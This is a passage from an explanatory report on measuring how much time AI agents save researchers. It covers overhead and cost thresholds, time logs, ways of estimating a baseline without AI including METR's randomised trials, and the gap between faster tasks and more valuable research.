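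Liao and colleagues also surveyed 251 of the participants. 智东西 reports that 45.4% named the time needed to check and correct output as a difficulty, more than named any other. Respondents estimated that work of equal quality would take 1.9 times as long without AI. Across eight activities, the estimates ranged from 1.35 times for research administration to 2.83 times for research software. People may misjudge such savings, but the pattern is plausible. Software had both the largest estimated gain and one of the highest rates of follow-up, which fits the rule for delegation, since checking can take many hours and still be worthwhile if writing the program by hand would take far longer.

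OpenAI's researchers are probably among the heaviest users of agents. As recently as May 2026, agents in the company's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they were running 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

Runtime has grown very quickly, but it is a poor measure of output, even apart from the time agents spend on dead ends. The figure would fall from 3.1 to 1.55 if a new model did the same work twice as fast, and it would double if agents took twice as long. Other measures in the OpenAI account are closer to research output but still hard to interpret. For example, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the available computing power had also grown. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers'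 effort. Commenting on an earlier OpenAI study of agent use, The Next Web said that time spent on verification and testing may also grow and absorb the gain from writing code faster.

### When agents cost more than people

The models in An's project cost $62 over ten days, so leaving them out would hardly have changed the result. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of model computation per day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. "Researcher" here includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The figures are based on the prices outside customers pay. OpenAI's own costs may be lower, but a university group working in the same way would have to pay something like these prices.

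How much faster must the work go to justify such a bill? Let *w* be the cost of a researcher hour and *m* the agents' cost for each researcher hour spent on the project. Without AI, the project costs its baseline hours times *w*. With agents, it costs *H* × (*w* + *m*). Using agents saves money only if

speedup in researcher hours > 1 + *m*/*w*.

Over an eight-hour day, $600 comes to $75 an hour. To cover that cost, the speedup would have to exceed 2.2x for the average professor in the survey by Bertolotti and colleagues, who earned about $63 an hour, but only 1.25x for a researcher who costs an employer $300 an hour. At $7,000 a day, the thresholds are about 15x for the professor and 3.9x for the $300-an-hour researcher. Heavy use of agents can therefore save money for a company that pays high salaries and lose money for a university department, even if both groups save the same number of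 hours.

The same correction applies to a single task. For the five-hour task with one hour of instructing and checking, suppose the researcher's time costs $60 an hour and each attempt costs $60 in model charges. The charges equal the cost of one more hour of the researcher's time, so the agent has to succeed more than 40% of the time, instead of 20%, to save money. After several failed attempts in a row, the model charges alone would exceed the cost of doing the task by hand.

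The cost is especially hard to judge when a task has no natural end. On optimisation problems, such as making a program faster or a model more accurate, a laboratory can always pay for one more attempt. In July 2026, METR (2026) introduced the *expenditure horizon* to summarise an agent's ability on such problems. A laboratory needs to know how good a result a given sum would buy from agents and from people. If agents do better on small budgets and people on large ones, then beyond some level of spending, the same improvement costs more from an agent than from a person.

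Safdar and Saadeldin's experiments show how quickly the return on an agent's work can fall. In one phase, the first six experiments raised accuracy from 69.7% to 92.5%, while the last 29 raised it from 94.1% to 95.1%, so each percentage point took about a hundred times as many experiments. An average over the whole phase would therefore be a bad guide to whether the next experiment was worth running. The figures do not show when the agent stopped saving the researcher time, because a human would also have found the last few points much harder and nobody worked on the same problem without an agent.

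### Whether the overhead will shrink

Defenders of large gains can reply that most of this overhead is temporary, because researchers learn how to write instructions, reuse their setups, and get better models every few months. If so, the overhead on a researcher's first project with agents is a poor guide to the overhead on later ones.

From January to July 2026, the success rate of agents on tasks set by OpenAI's researchers generally rose across several levels of difficulty. Safdar and Saadeldin usually had to fix each kind of failure only once. Agents also seem to have reduced the time that OpenAI's researchers spend asking colleagues for technical help. Fewer people came to the sessions where several teams helped researchers with faulty experiments, and one team stopped holding them. A log of one researcher's hours would not include the time those colleagues saved.

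Other evidence suggests that overhead per project may fall more slowly than overhead per task. As agents improve, researchers give them harder work. OpenAI's staff have been delegating longer and more complex tasks over time, and more complex tasks need more human steering. Alzahrani also delegated a wider range of work as the system grew. In both cases, the agents may have become much more useful while the researchers spent as much time each day on checking as before.

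Researchers may also have to repeat the set-up work. The 1.48x speedup in the invented example assumes that 30 hours of preparation last for ten projects. If new models or tools make the researcher repeat that work after every three projects, *F*/*N* rises to 10 hours, *H* rises to 34 hours and the average speedup falls to 1.18x. Researchers whose projects resemble each other will keep more of the benefit than those who start with a new kind of data each time.

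Researchers should eventually be able to check less as agents make fewer errors, but only after they have found out how rare the errors are. Suppose a six-hour check catches 75% of serious errors, and finding one early saves 60 hours. The check is worth its time if more than about 13% of results contain such an error, since 0.13 × 0.75 × 60 is about 6. If the error rate falls to 2%, the check saves less than one hour on average, and the researcher should check only a sample or only the riskiest steps. But someone must already have checked many results to know that the rate is 2%, and the rate may change with the next model or the next kind of task.

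Removing all overhead would still leave *U*. In the invented example, halving every recurring kind of overhead would cut *H* without set-up from 24 hours to 17 and raise the speedup from 1.67x to 2.4x. With no overhead, the speedup would be 4x, because the researcher would still do 10 of the original 40 hours of work. For larger gains, agents would have to take over some of those 10 hours too. The five runs without research advice show that this is possible, but their reviews show why the researcher may want to keep those hours.

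### What a time log should record

A researcher could settle many of these uncertainties with a simple log. The researcher mainly needs to record the purpose of each block of time as it happens, because nobody can work that out later from message counts or agent runtime. The invented entry below covers a morning in which an agent cleaned a survey file.

| Minutes | What the researcher did | Term |
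|---|---|---|
| 30 | Wrote instructions and chose example records | *P* |
| 40 | Read a paper for the project while the agent ran | *U* |
| 10 | Waited for the agent to finish | *W* |
| 50 | Compared 50 cleaned records with the originals | *V* |
| 30 | Corrected dates that the agent had misread | *R* |

The researcher worked for 160 minutes, but only 120 of them count toward the cleaning, because the reading would have been necessary anyway. If cleaning the file by hand would have taken four hours, the speedup is 2x before counting set-up time. The researcher should write down the four-hour estimate before starting the agent, so that the result cannot influence it. The agent's 50 minutes of runtime and its charges go in separate columns.

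Researchers should keep a separate running total of set-up time and note which projects use the set-up. That total should include trial runs that led nowhere, such as the 13 development runs behind the five papers. The log should also include abandoned tasks. Otherwise the average covers only the attempts that worked, and a researcher who gives up on an agent after three hours and does the job by hand appears never to have used one.

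*Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* proposes stating the numerator, denominator, time window and calculation rule for each measure of such a system. It also suggests tracking the cost of each completed piece of work instead of the volume of text that the models process. For a research group, a completed piece of work might be a checked dataset or an accepted analysis. Counting only work that has passed a check discourages the group from raising its measured speedup by checking less.

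Log entries also have to stay open after the project ends. If the researcher discovers in March that the agent misread a column in January, the hours spent tracing the mistake and rerunning the analysis belong to the January task. The same applies to mistakes in work done by hand, or the comparison would be biased against the agents. A year-long log that includes these corrections could show whether a 2x speedup measured in January was still 2x by December.

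## Estimating how long the work would have taken without AI

The speedup from agents is the time a project would have taken without them divided by the time it took with them. Researchers can log the time with agents, but they usually have to guess the time without them, because they rarely do the same project twice. Even repeating a project wouldn't give a fair comparison, since the researcher would already know the answer and where the data were faulty. If the guess is twice the true time, the estimated speedup will also be twice the true one, even if the log is accurate.

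The baseline can come from the researcher's own estimate, a language model's estimate based on a record of the work, earlier projects, or an experiment that randomly assigns some tasks to be done without AI.

### Asking the researcher

Asking researchers for their own estimate takes almost no effort. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a case study of 13 climate scientists who worked with an AI assistant, a survey afterwards asked how many person-hours a similar contribution would typically take without the assistant. It also asked the scientists to choose a speedup from a list that went from "1x (No speedup)" straight to "2x–3x faster", so a scientist who had saved a quarter of the time, a speedup of 1.33x, had no accurate option.

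Someone who estimates how much time AI saves can misjudge the time without AI, the time with it, or both. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, measured the two errors separately on 24 short tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming five Olympic medalists. One group of participants predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot. Another group did the tasks with or without the chatbot, assigned at random.

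| Average time per task | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

Participants' predictions for working without AI were close to correct. Nearly all of the error was in their predictions for working with AI. When using AI, they spent longer writing the prompt than dealing with the response. The measured saving of 7.5 seconds was too small to distinguish from zero, and on the easier tasks the chatbot made people 10 seconds slower. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports a related experiment in which people expected to save 68.5 seconds, but AI saved them 26 seconds on difficult tasks and nothing measurable on easy ones.

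Using AI didn't correct the mistake. Yu and colleagues had some participants do two tasks with the chatbot and others do them alone. Those who used the chatbot were more inclined to believe it saved time afterwards, and they chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% in the other group.

These tasks took less than five minutes each, and a minute of prompting hardly matters in an analysis that takes a week. The results still suggest that researchers should estimate only the time without AI and measure the time with AI by the clock. This avoids the error that asking them how much faster they were can introduce.

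Estimating the time without AI is also much harder for a long project than for a short task. People often underestimate how long large projects will take, which would make both the baseline and the estimated speedup too low. But someone looking back on a successful project with agents may imagine an unusually laborious way of doing it without them. An's six-month estimate could therefore be too low or too high.

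### Asking a language model

A language model can read the written record of an agent's work and estimate how long a person would have needed. Anthropic had Claude do this for 100,000 conversations. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says* reports that tasks needing about 90 minutes of human work took roughly 80% less time, a speedup of 5x. But a conversation doesn't show how long the user later spent checking the answer.

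A METR researcher applied a similar method to coding agents, with a more direct measure of human time. The data were 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026. One model summarised what the agent had done in each transcript and kept the changes to the code. A second model, the judge, then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful output.

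The judge had to assign zero minutes to failed work, abandoned requests and setting up agents, but the time staff spent on them still counted toward the total with AI.

To measure the time a person spent working with agents, the researcher divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was using several agents. This rule can underestimate or overestimate the person's time. If someone types an instruction at 9:05, reads the agent's output for half an hour and replies at 9:35, only two windows count, or 20 minutes. But someone who types one short message in each of three windows and otherwise works on something else is counted as spending 30 minutes.

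METR reports speedups between about 1.5x and 13x for the seven people. To check the judge, five staff members estimated the time without AI for 34 pieces of work, 26 of them from their own transcripts. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, so a measured 6x could be 2x or 3x. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. This is little evidence that the speedups are the right size, because a judge that doubled every human estimate would double every speedup and still have a perfect correlation.

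The judge tended to give longer times than the humans. It often counted work as successful when the user had just left the session, and it could not account for later sessions that undid or repeated earlier work. Several staff members also estimated their own speedups for a few days, and all their estimates were below the figure from the transcripts.

The author calls the result a "soft upper bound" on the true gain. It is an upper bound partly because the judge's estimates are based on an engineer who is slower than a specialist doing familiar work. People also use agents on tasks where they expect them to help, and on some tasks they would otherwise have skipped. The transcripts also leave out the rest of the day, and a person who codes for four hours at 4x and spends four hours in meetings has an overall speedup of only 2.5x. The bound is soft because the transcripts don't include work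 in other AI tools, and someone who gained even more from those could exceed it.

The person with the highest speedup also ran the most agents at once, averaging at least 2.3, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Running agents in parallel may well have caused part of the speedup. It may also have led to more low-value work, for which the method still counts the full time the work would have taken without AI.

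### Comparing with earlier work

A research group that recorded its hours before it used agents can compare them with its hours afterward, so it doesn't have to estimate either number. But other things change at the same time. The researcher gains experience, the group hires a programmer, or the next dataset is cleaner.

A comparison group removes some of these influences. For example, a team's average time per analysis might fall from 40 hours to 25 after it adopts agents, an apparent speedup of 1.6x. Over the same period, a similar team without agents might go from 40 hours to 32, a speedup of 1.25x, because both teams have started using better data. The speedup attributable to the agents is then 1.6/1.25, or 1.28x. This estimate assumes that the teams would have improved equally without agents, which is doubtful if the more ambitious team adopted them first.

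Comparing a researcher's projects before and after adopting agents can also mislead. Researchers may try agents after a project that went unusually badly, and the next project would probably have gone faster anyway, so the comparison would overstate the time saved. It could also underestimate the benefit if researchers use agents to take on harder problems, because their hours per project might not fall even though each project achieves more.

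Many organisations record output instead of hours, and AI can inflate the amount recorded. Programmers who use AI may write longer code for the same purpose or split one change into several. In METR's first randomised trial, tasks took longer with AI, but programmers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected the work to take, so counting lines would have suggested a large gain.

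*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes records that the software company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026, the gains in individual output had persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster. The equivalent in research would be more drafts per month and a much larger rise in the hours co-authors spend correcting them. Counts of output therefore usually overstate the gain, unless they include only work that has passed the same checks as before.

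### METR's first randomised trial

Random assignment deals with most of these problems. People list the tasks they intend to do, and the experimenter randomly picks which ones they may do with AI. Apart from chance differences, the two sets of tasks then differ only in whether AI was available. The time spent on the tasks done without AI is the baseline, so nobody has to estimate it.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial of this kind. The 16 participants were experienced programmers who had worked on their own large open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip for each task then decided whether AI was allowed (136 tasks) or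 forbidden (110 tasks).

When AI was allowed, the programmers could use any tool they liked or none. They mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models in the first half of 2025. METR paid them $150 an hour. The programmers reported their own working time, including time spent on changes a reviewer requested, and usually recorded their screens.

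The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers had forecast that AI would reduce the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed the reduction had been 20%. Outside experts forecast larger reductions, averaging 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning researchers.

A 20% reduction in time is a speedup of 1.25x, but the measured figure was 0.84x, so the programmers overstated their speedup by a factor of about 1.5. An error of this size is serious when gains are small, since it could turn a true 1x into a reported 1.5x. It is far too small to turn a true 1x into a figure like An's 13x. However, estimates for a six-month project could be much further off than estimates for two-hour tasks.

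The programmers misjudged the effect of AI, but they were reasonably good at judging their work in general. Tasks they expected to be long tended to be long, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

Why did AI slow them down? Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- The programmers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help.
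- They already knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add.
- The projects were large and complex, with more than a million lines of code on average.
- The AI was unreliable. Programmers accepted less than 44% of what it generated, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.
- Much of the knowledge needed for the work was not written down where the AI could use it.

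The screen recordings support part of this account. With AI, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they also had to prompt the AI, wait for it (4% of their time), and review and clean up its output (9%). They were also idle slightly more often. The evidence for each explanation is weaker than the evidence for the slowdown itself, because 246 tasks are too few to divide into many smaller groups.

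The evidence did not support several explanations that would have undermined the result. Programmers who used similar editors with and without AI were also slower with AI, and few used AI when it was forbidden. The evidence was unclear for ten other factors. For example, heavy users of AI may have been less willing to take part, and some participants may have accepted slower work because it was less tiring.

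Lijo (2026) re-analysed the same data in *Counting the Bandages* and found that they support more than one headline figure. The 19% increase is for a typical task. Total hours, which give long tasks more weight, rose by 24%. That figure includes a correction because the tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly longer, and without it the increase was 34%. A stricter method for small samples widens the range for the 19% figure so that it just includes no effect.

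A trial of this kind measures the average effect of AI but gives very little information about individual tasks, because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. An average slowdown could mean that AI slowed nearly every task a little, or that it sped up most tasks and greatly slowed a few. Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on between 3% and 82% of the tasks.

These results come from the AI tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues cautioned that more reliable models might speed up the same programmers, and that people working on small or unfamiliar projects might already be faster with AI.

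### Why the follow-up is weak evidence

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Ten programmers from the first trial returned and 47 new ones joined, with more than 800 tasks between them. The returning programmers took 18% less time when AI was allowed, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

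Both intervals include an effect of zero. METR called the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speedup had increased, mainly because many programmers by then no longer wanted to work without AI. This changed who took part and which tasks they submitted.

| Problem | Likely effect on the measured speedup |
|---|---|
| Some programmers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI | Too low, because people who expected the most from AI were missing |
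| Between 30% and 50% of programmers withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI | Too low, because tasks with large expected savings were missing |
| Pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour | Probably too low, because lower pay made refusing and withholding more likely |
| Some programmers left tasks unfinished when AI was forbidden | Too low if the unfinished tasks were the slowest ones |
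| Some worked on other things while agents ran, or ran several agents at once | Too low if they counted the other work, too high if they forgot time spent supervising |
| The quality of the finished work sometimes differed | Either direction |

Withholding even a few tasks from a trial can greatly lower the measured speedup. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 75% on the other four. If the programmer submits only the first six, the measured speedup is 1.11x. Across all ten tasks, AI would cut the time from 20 hours to 12.8, a speedup of 1.56x. One participant described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

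METR's view that the measured speedup is probably too low is plausible, but it depends on programmers being able to predict, at least roughly, which tasks AI would speed up. In the first trial, they expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down. If their predictions were just as poor in the second trial, the tasks they withheld would not necessarily have had larger time savings than the rest, and the bias would be smaller.

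The concurrency problem is harder to solve with a better sample. Timing one task at a time made sense when a programmer and an AI model worked on it together. When a programmer supervises four agents on four tasks, each task may take 60 minutes from start to finish but only 15 minutes of the programmer's attention. If the programmer records 60 minutes for every task, the log shows four hours of work when only one hour has passed. A trial that doesn't correct for this could report that AI slowed down someone who is getting far more done with it.

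### Trials on research tasks

Open-source programming resembles some research, but it doesn't involve judging whether a statistical model suits the data. In Seascapemodels' *Do AI coding agents save scientists time?*, an ecologist argues that only a randomised trial that times scientists until they fully complete a task can settle whether agents help them. In earlier tests, the ecologist had found that agents could produce complete analyses that ran without problems but contained subtle logical errors.

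Two trials have come close to this, both on *computational reproduction*, which is running a published study's code on its data to see whether it produces the reported results. The larger trial, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT freely, and others had to let ChatGPT lead the work without looking at the article or code themselves. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a social science paper, look for coding errors and propose further tests.

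Teams without AI reproduced the results 94% of the time and AI-assisted teams 91% of the time, with no significant difference in speed. AI-led teams succeeded only 37% of the time and were slower. AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors than teams without AI (0.74 per team compared with 1.70), which would not have shown up if the trial had measured only time and successful reproductions.

Brodeur and colleagues ran these events in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested a much more capable agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, on similar work. Five people with master's degrees in data science made 50 attempts, half of them with the agent, to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Each paper had at least one attempt with the agent and one without,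 by different people.

Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. This probably understates the difference, because five of the 25 manual sessions reached the three-hour limit without finishing, while none of the sessions with the agent did. Those five count as three hours each, even if finishing would have taken longer.

The saving in researcher hours may have been even larger. The agent completed 19 of its 25 tasks without help after a person had started it, but the trial timed whole sessions, not just the minutes the person spent on them. A person who spent 20 minutes on a one-hour session and the rest on other work would have used only a third of the recorded time. However, the researchers had written the participants' prompt beforehand, so the recorded time excludes that part of the set-up.

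The findings of Nadgir and colleagues should be treated with caution because the five participants were study authors and knew when they were using the agent. There were also no independently verified results to check their answers against, so the study measured how quickly they finished but not how often they were right.

*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) covers a more routine research task, in which thirteen clinical research coordinators entered information from clinical trial plans into spreadsheets. For one plan they started with an empty spreadsheet, and for another they corrected one that AI had filled in. The median time fell by 40%, from 150 minutes to 90, a speedup of 1.67x. The mean fell less, from about 168 minutes to 121, or 1.39x. The mean is better for planning a year's work, because the total hours include the slow cases.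 Neither figure includes the time needed to build and run the AI system.

Trials can also mislead when they time only the people who finish. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by employees of the design company Figma, in which some of the 100 participants had access to one of the company's AI tools. Among those who completed the tasks, people with the tool took about 20% less time. But if the tool helped weaker participants finish slowly instead of giving up, their slow times would count only in the AI group, and the comparison would understate the tool's benefit. If frustrated users of the tool gave up, the comparison would overstate it.

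Such trials would be more useful if they measured errors both with and without AI. Lijo proposes dividing the minutes saved per task by the additional errors per task, which gives the correction time per error at which AI stops saving time. In an earlier experiment, management consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. One group saved 11.5 minutes per task, but its share of wrong answers rose by 24.5 percentage points. Since 11.5/0.245 is about 47, GPT-4 saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes. Correcting a mistake in a published paper almost certainly takes longer.

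### Designs that could work better

An individual researcher can run a small version of METR's trial. The researcher lists suitable tasks in advance, estimates how long each would take by hand, and flips a coin for each to decide whether to give it to an agent. All the tasks come from the same person's work, so differences in skill between people don't affect the comparison.

The number of tasks needed depends mostly on the size of the gain. With as much variation as in METR's first trial, Lijo calculates that 246 tasks were enough to reliably detect a change of about 25%, while a change of 10% would require about 1,350. By the same calculation, a speedup of 1.5x would require about 75 tasks, and 2x only about 26. Confirming a large gain therefore takes fairly little extra time. If each task takes four hours by hand and two with an agent, doing 13 of the 26 by hand adds 26 hours to the researcher's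 work.

This method works less well for whole projects. Few researchers complete 26 projects in a decade, and a speedup on separate tasks may not carry over to the project that contains them. Tasks done with and without AI can also affect each other. If an agent wrote the data-cleaning code last week, the researcher may need longer to extend it by hand this week, which would inflate the estimate of how long the work takes without AI.

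Randomising people instead of tasks would avoid this interference and stop participants from withholding tasks. But METR expects even more people to refuse to take part if they might have to give up AI entirely, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. METR is also considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone does the same prescribed tasks. Participants couldn't withhold prescribed tasks, but those tasks may not resemble the work that people would choose.

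METR suggests letting participants work on many tasks at once, or giving them larger tasks, to capture the benefit of using several agents. A researcher could also randomly assign whole weeks to working with or without AI, and count how many tasks from a fixed list are finished and checked each week. This would avoid having to work out how an hour of attention was split among four agents, but there are only 52 weeks in a year to assign.

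Another option is to compare successive models by giving one group the current model and another the previous one, so nobody has to work without AI. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) takes a related approach, examining how the time people spent on consulting, data analysis and management tasks varied with the model's release date and the computing power used to train it.

Such comparisons show how much better the new model is than the old one, but they don't provide a baseline without AI. Getting one requires multiplying the gains of several model generations, which compounds small errors. Four successive gains of 1.3x make 2.9x, but if each true gain was 1.2x, the total is only 2.1x. The tasks also change. Once a model does a job almost instantly, people stop spending time on it, so they would learn little about their current work from a new trial on that job.

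The most promising use of random assignment may be to correct the easier methods, since no practical method works for every project. METR proposes checking its transcript method against a randomised trial. If the transcript method estimates a speedup of 8x on tasks where the trial finds 4x, researchers could halve its estimates for similar tasks. They would need to repeat the check as models and tasks changed, but only a small share of the work would have to be done without AI each time.

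## Faster tasks and more valuable research

Even if a researcher has logged every hour, measured the baseline fairly and found that AI made coding four times faster, they don't necessarily produce four times as much useful research. When AI makes some tasks quicker, people do more of them, even when those tasks matter less than their other work (task substitution). The steps that AI doesn't speed up also limit how much sooner a project can finish.

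### Why 2.5x and 1.6x can both be right

If coding is four times faster with AI, but reading, planning and discussion take as long as before, how much faster is the whole day's work?

If the researcher *now* spends half of an eight-hour day coding, those four hours produce code that would have taken 16 hours without AI. Including the other four hours of work, the whole day's output would have taken 20 hours, so the researcher does 2.5 times as much of this mix of work in a day as they would without AI.

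If the researcher spent half of an eight-hour day coding *before* AI arrived, those four hours shrink to one. The same day's work then takes five hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.6x.

The researcher's current work would take 2.5 times as long without AI, while the work they did before AI goes 1.6 times as fast with it. The 1.6x is the relevant figure for planning a project whose tasks are already fixed. People who estimate how long a past week's work with agents would have taken by hand get the same kind of figure as the 2.5x, as METR's study of coding transcripts did.

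In general, let *k* be the speedup on coding, *s* the share of time spent on coding before AI, and *s′* the share afterwards. Then

gain on old tasks = 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*),

gain on new tasks = 1 − *s′* + *s′k*.

To calculate either gain from "Coding is half my job and AI makes it four times faster", we therefore need to know whether coding was half the job before or after the researcher started using AI.

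Neither figure measures how much more the day's work is worth. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, a METR paper, show that under certain assumptions the value gain lies between them:

gain on old tasks ≤ value gain ≤ gain on new tasks.

### Deriving the inequality

Suppose a researcher spends half of an eight-hour day coding, both before and after AI arrives. The old day's work now takes five hours, so the researcher could do 1.6 times as much of each task in eight. If that is worth 1.6 times as much, the value of the day rises by a factor of at least 1.6, because the researcher can always choose to do more of each task in this way and will choose a different mix only if it is worth more.

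Without AI, the new day's work would take 20 hours, so the researcher could have done 40% of it in eight hours, for 40% of the value. Before AI, the researcher chose to do something else with the day, so the old day must have been worth at least 40% of the new one. The value gain is therefore at most 1/0.4, or 2.5x.

The argument needs three assumptions:

- The researcher has a fixed amount of time and divides it so that the work is as valuable as possible.
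- The researcher knows how long each task takes with and without AI.
- Doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much.

All three assumptions can fail in research. The programmers in METR's first trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, so they could not have divided their time well. Researchers may also spend time on AI because they are still learning to use it. METR notes that such influences could even reverse the inequality. The third assumption fails if a group learns less from a second batch of experiments than from the first. If doubling all the work raises its value by only 50%, the gain in value could be smaller than the gain on old tasks.

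Economists have a very similar result for the cost of living, with prices in place of hours. Suppose a household spends half its budget on meat, and the price of meat falls to a quarter of what it was. The same budget would now buy 1.6 times the old shopping. If the household still spends half its budget on meat, its new shopping would have cost 2.5 times the budget at the old prices. A Laspeyres price index is based on the old shopping and a Paasche index on the new. Konüs showed in 1924 that, under assumptions like those above, the true change in the cost of living lies between the two.

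The position of the value gain between the two limits depends on how well one kind of work can replace another. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, ε. It is zero if a project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and it rises as extra coding becomes a better replacement for the rest. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives the value gain for a constant elasticity as

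value gain = (1 − *s* + *s* × *k*^(ε−1))^(1/(ε−1)),

which becomes *k*^*s* when ε is 1. Nobody has to guess ε if the shares of time before and after AI are both known, because

*s′*/(1 − *s′*) = *s*/(1 − *s*) × *k*^(ε−1).

The table applies these formulas to three invented researchers who all code four times faster.

| Coding share before AI | Coding share with AI | Gain on old tasks | Value gain | Gain on new tasks |
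|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 1.6x | 1.6x | 1.6x |
| 50% | 50% | 1.6x | 2.0x | 2.5x |
| 10% | 50% | 1.08x | 1.45x | 2.5x |

Looking back on their day, the last two researchers would report the same speedup, but the gain in value is much smaller for the one who rarely coded before. A time log from before they used agents would show the difference.

The limits on the value gain also move further apart as AI gets faster. If coding takes half the day both before and after a 2x coding speedup, the value gain is between 1.33x and 1.5x, so it hardly matters which tasks the researcher uses for the calculation. With a 20x speedup, the gain is between 1.9x and 10.5x.

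### Cadillac tasks

Cunningham gives the extreme example of a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. A household that bought no gold before would save nothing on its old purchases. If it then spent 1% of its income on gold, its new purchases would have cost about twice its income at the old price. But the household isn't twice as rich, because it was content with steel and bronze when gold was expensive.

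Cunningham and Whitfill use the name *Cadillac tasks* for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. The name comes from a comparison with cars. If a Cadillac suddenly costs the same as a Toyota, a Toyota driver may buy one, but the driver gains less than the difference between the old prices. One of the two researchers, for example, started building personal apps when a model could write a working one in a single attempt. The time needed to build an app fell from months to minutes, but this person had hardly built any before, which suggests they weren't worth much.

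Literature reviews can be Cadillac tasks too. Cunningham imagines using ChatGPT for five minutes a day to do reviews that would take eight hours by hand, so that each day seems to contain 16 hours of work. But if Cunningham would never have spent eight hours on those reviews, they are worth less than eight hours of work, and possibly only a little more than five minutes of it.

Researchers appear to use agents often for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. When Anthropic surveyed its own engineers and researchers in 2025, they said that 27% of their work with Claude would not have happened without it. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, lists examples from colleagues, including a diagram of every dependency between the tasks in a project and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. A researcher who spends an hour on a dashboard that would have taken 25 hours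 without an agent presumably thinks it is worth an hour, but not necessarily 25.

The 27% is not an estimate of wasted time, because work that nobody would have done by hand can still be important.

Broad categories of work can also hide task substitution. An Anthropic estimate put the overall productivity gain from Claude at about 17%, based partly on how much working time people spent on various kinds of tasks before AI. Using old time shares should make the estimate too low, but METR suspects it is too high because the 5x speedup in the calculation comes from the specific requests people bring to Claude. A scientist may spend as much time on reading as before but ask Claude mainly for summaries and translations that used to be too much trouble. Those requests may go five times faster while the rest of the reading hardly speeds up.

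An experimenter can prevent task substitution by giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, participants had eight hours of active human time to speed up a script that trains a language model. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. The study compares two models, so it does not measure the speedup over working without AI. It also does not measure how much of their time researchers would spend on such a task, or how valuable a faster script is.

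### A survey that separated value from speed

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. It asked them how much faster AI made their tasks and, separately, how much more value they produced with it. Value meant whatever the respondents, their teams or their leadership would find valuable.

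The median answer was 3x for speed. For value, METR asked three questions:

- How many months would it have taken to deliver work as valuable as last month's without AI?
- How many copies of the respondent, working without AI, would the team need to hire as a replacement?
- What fraction of the value would the respondent have produced without AI?

The median answers to these questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x. Respondents estimated that their value gain had been 1.3x a year earlier and expected it to be 2.5x by March 2027.

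METR had predicted that task substitution would make the speed figure higher, and arithmetic shows that it could produce a gap of this size. Suppose a researcher spends 27% of their time on extra work that AI makes six times faster, and the rest on work it makes twice as fast. Without AI, the day's output would take 0.27 × 6 + 0.73 × 2, or about 3.1 days. If the extra work is worth nothing, the value gain is only 1.46x. If an hour spent on it is worth as much as an hour spent on the other work, the value gain is 2x. The two speedups are invented, so this does not show that substitution caused the gap in the survey, but an unusual amount of substitution would not be needed to cause it.

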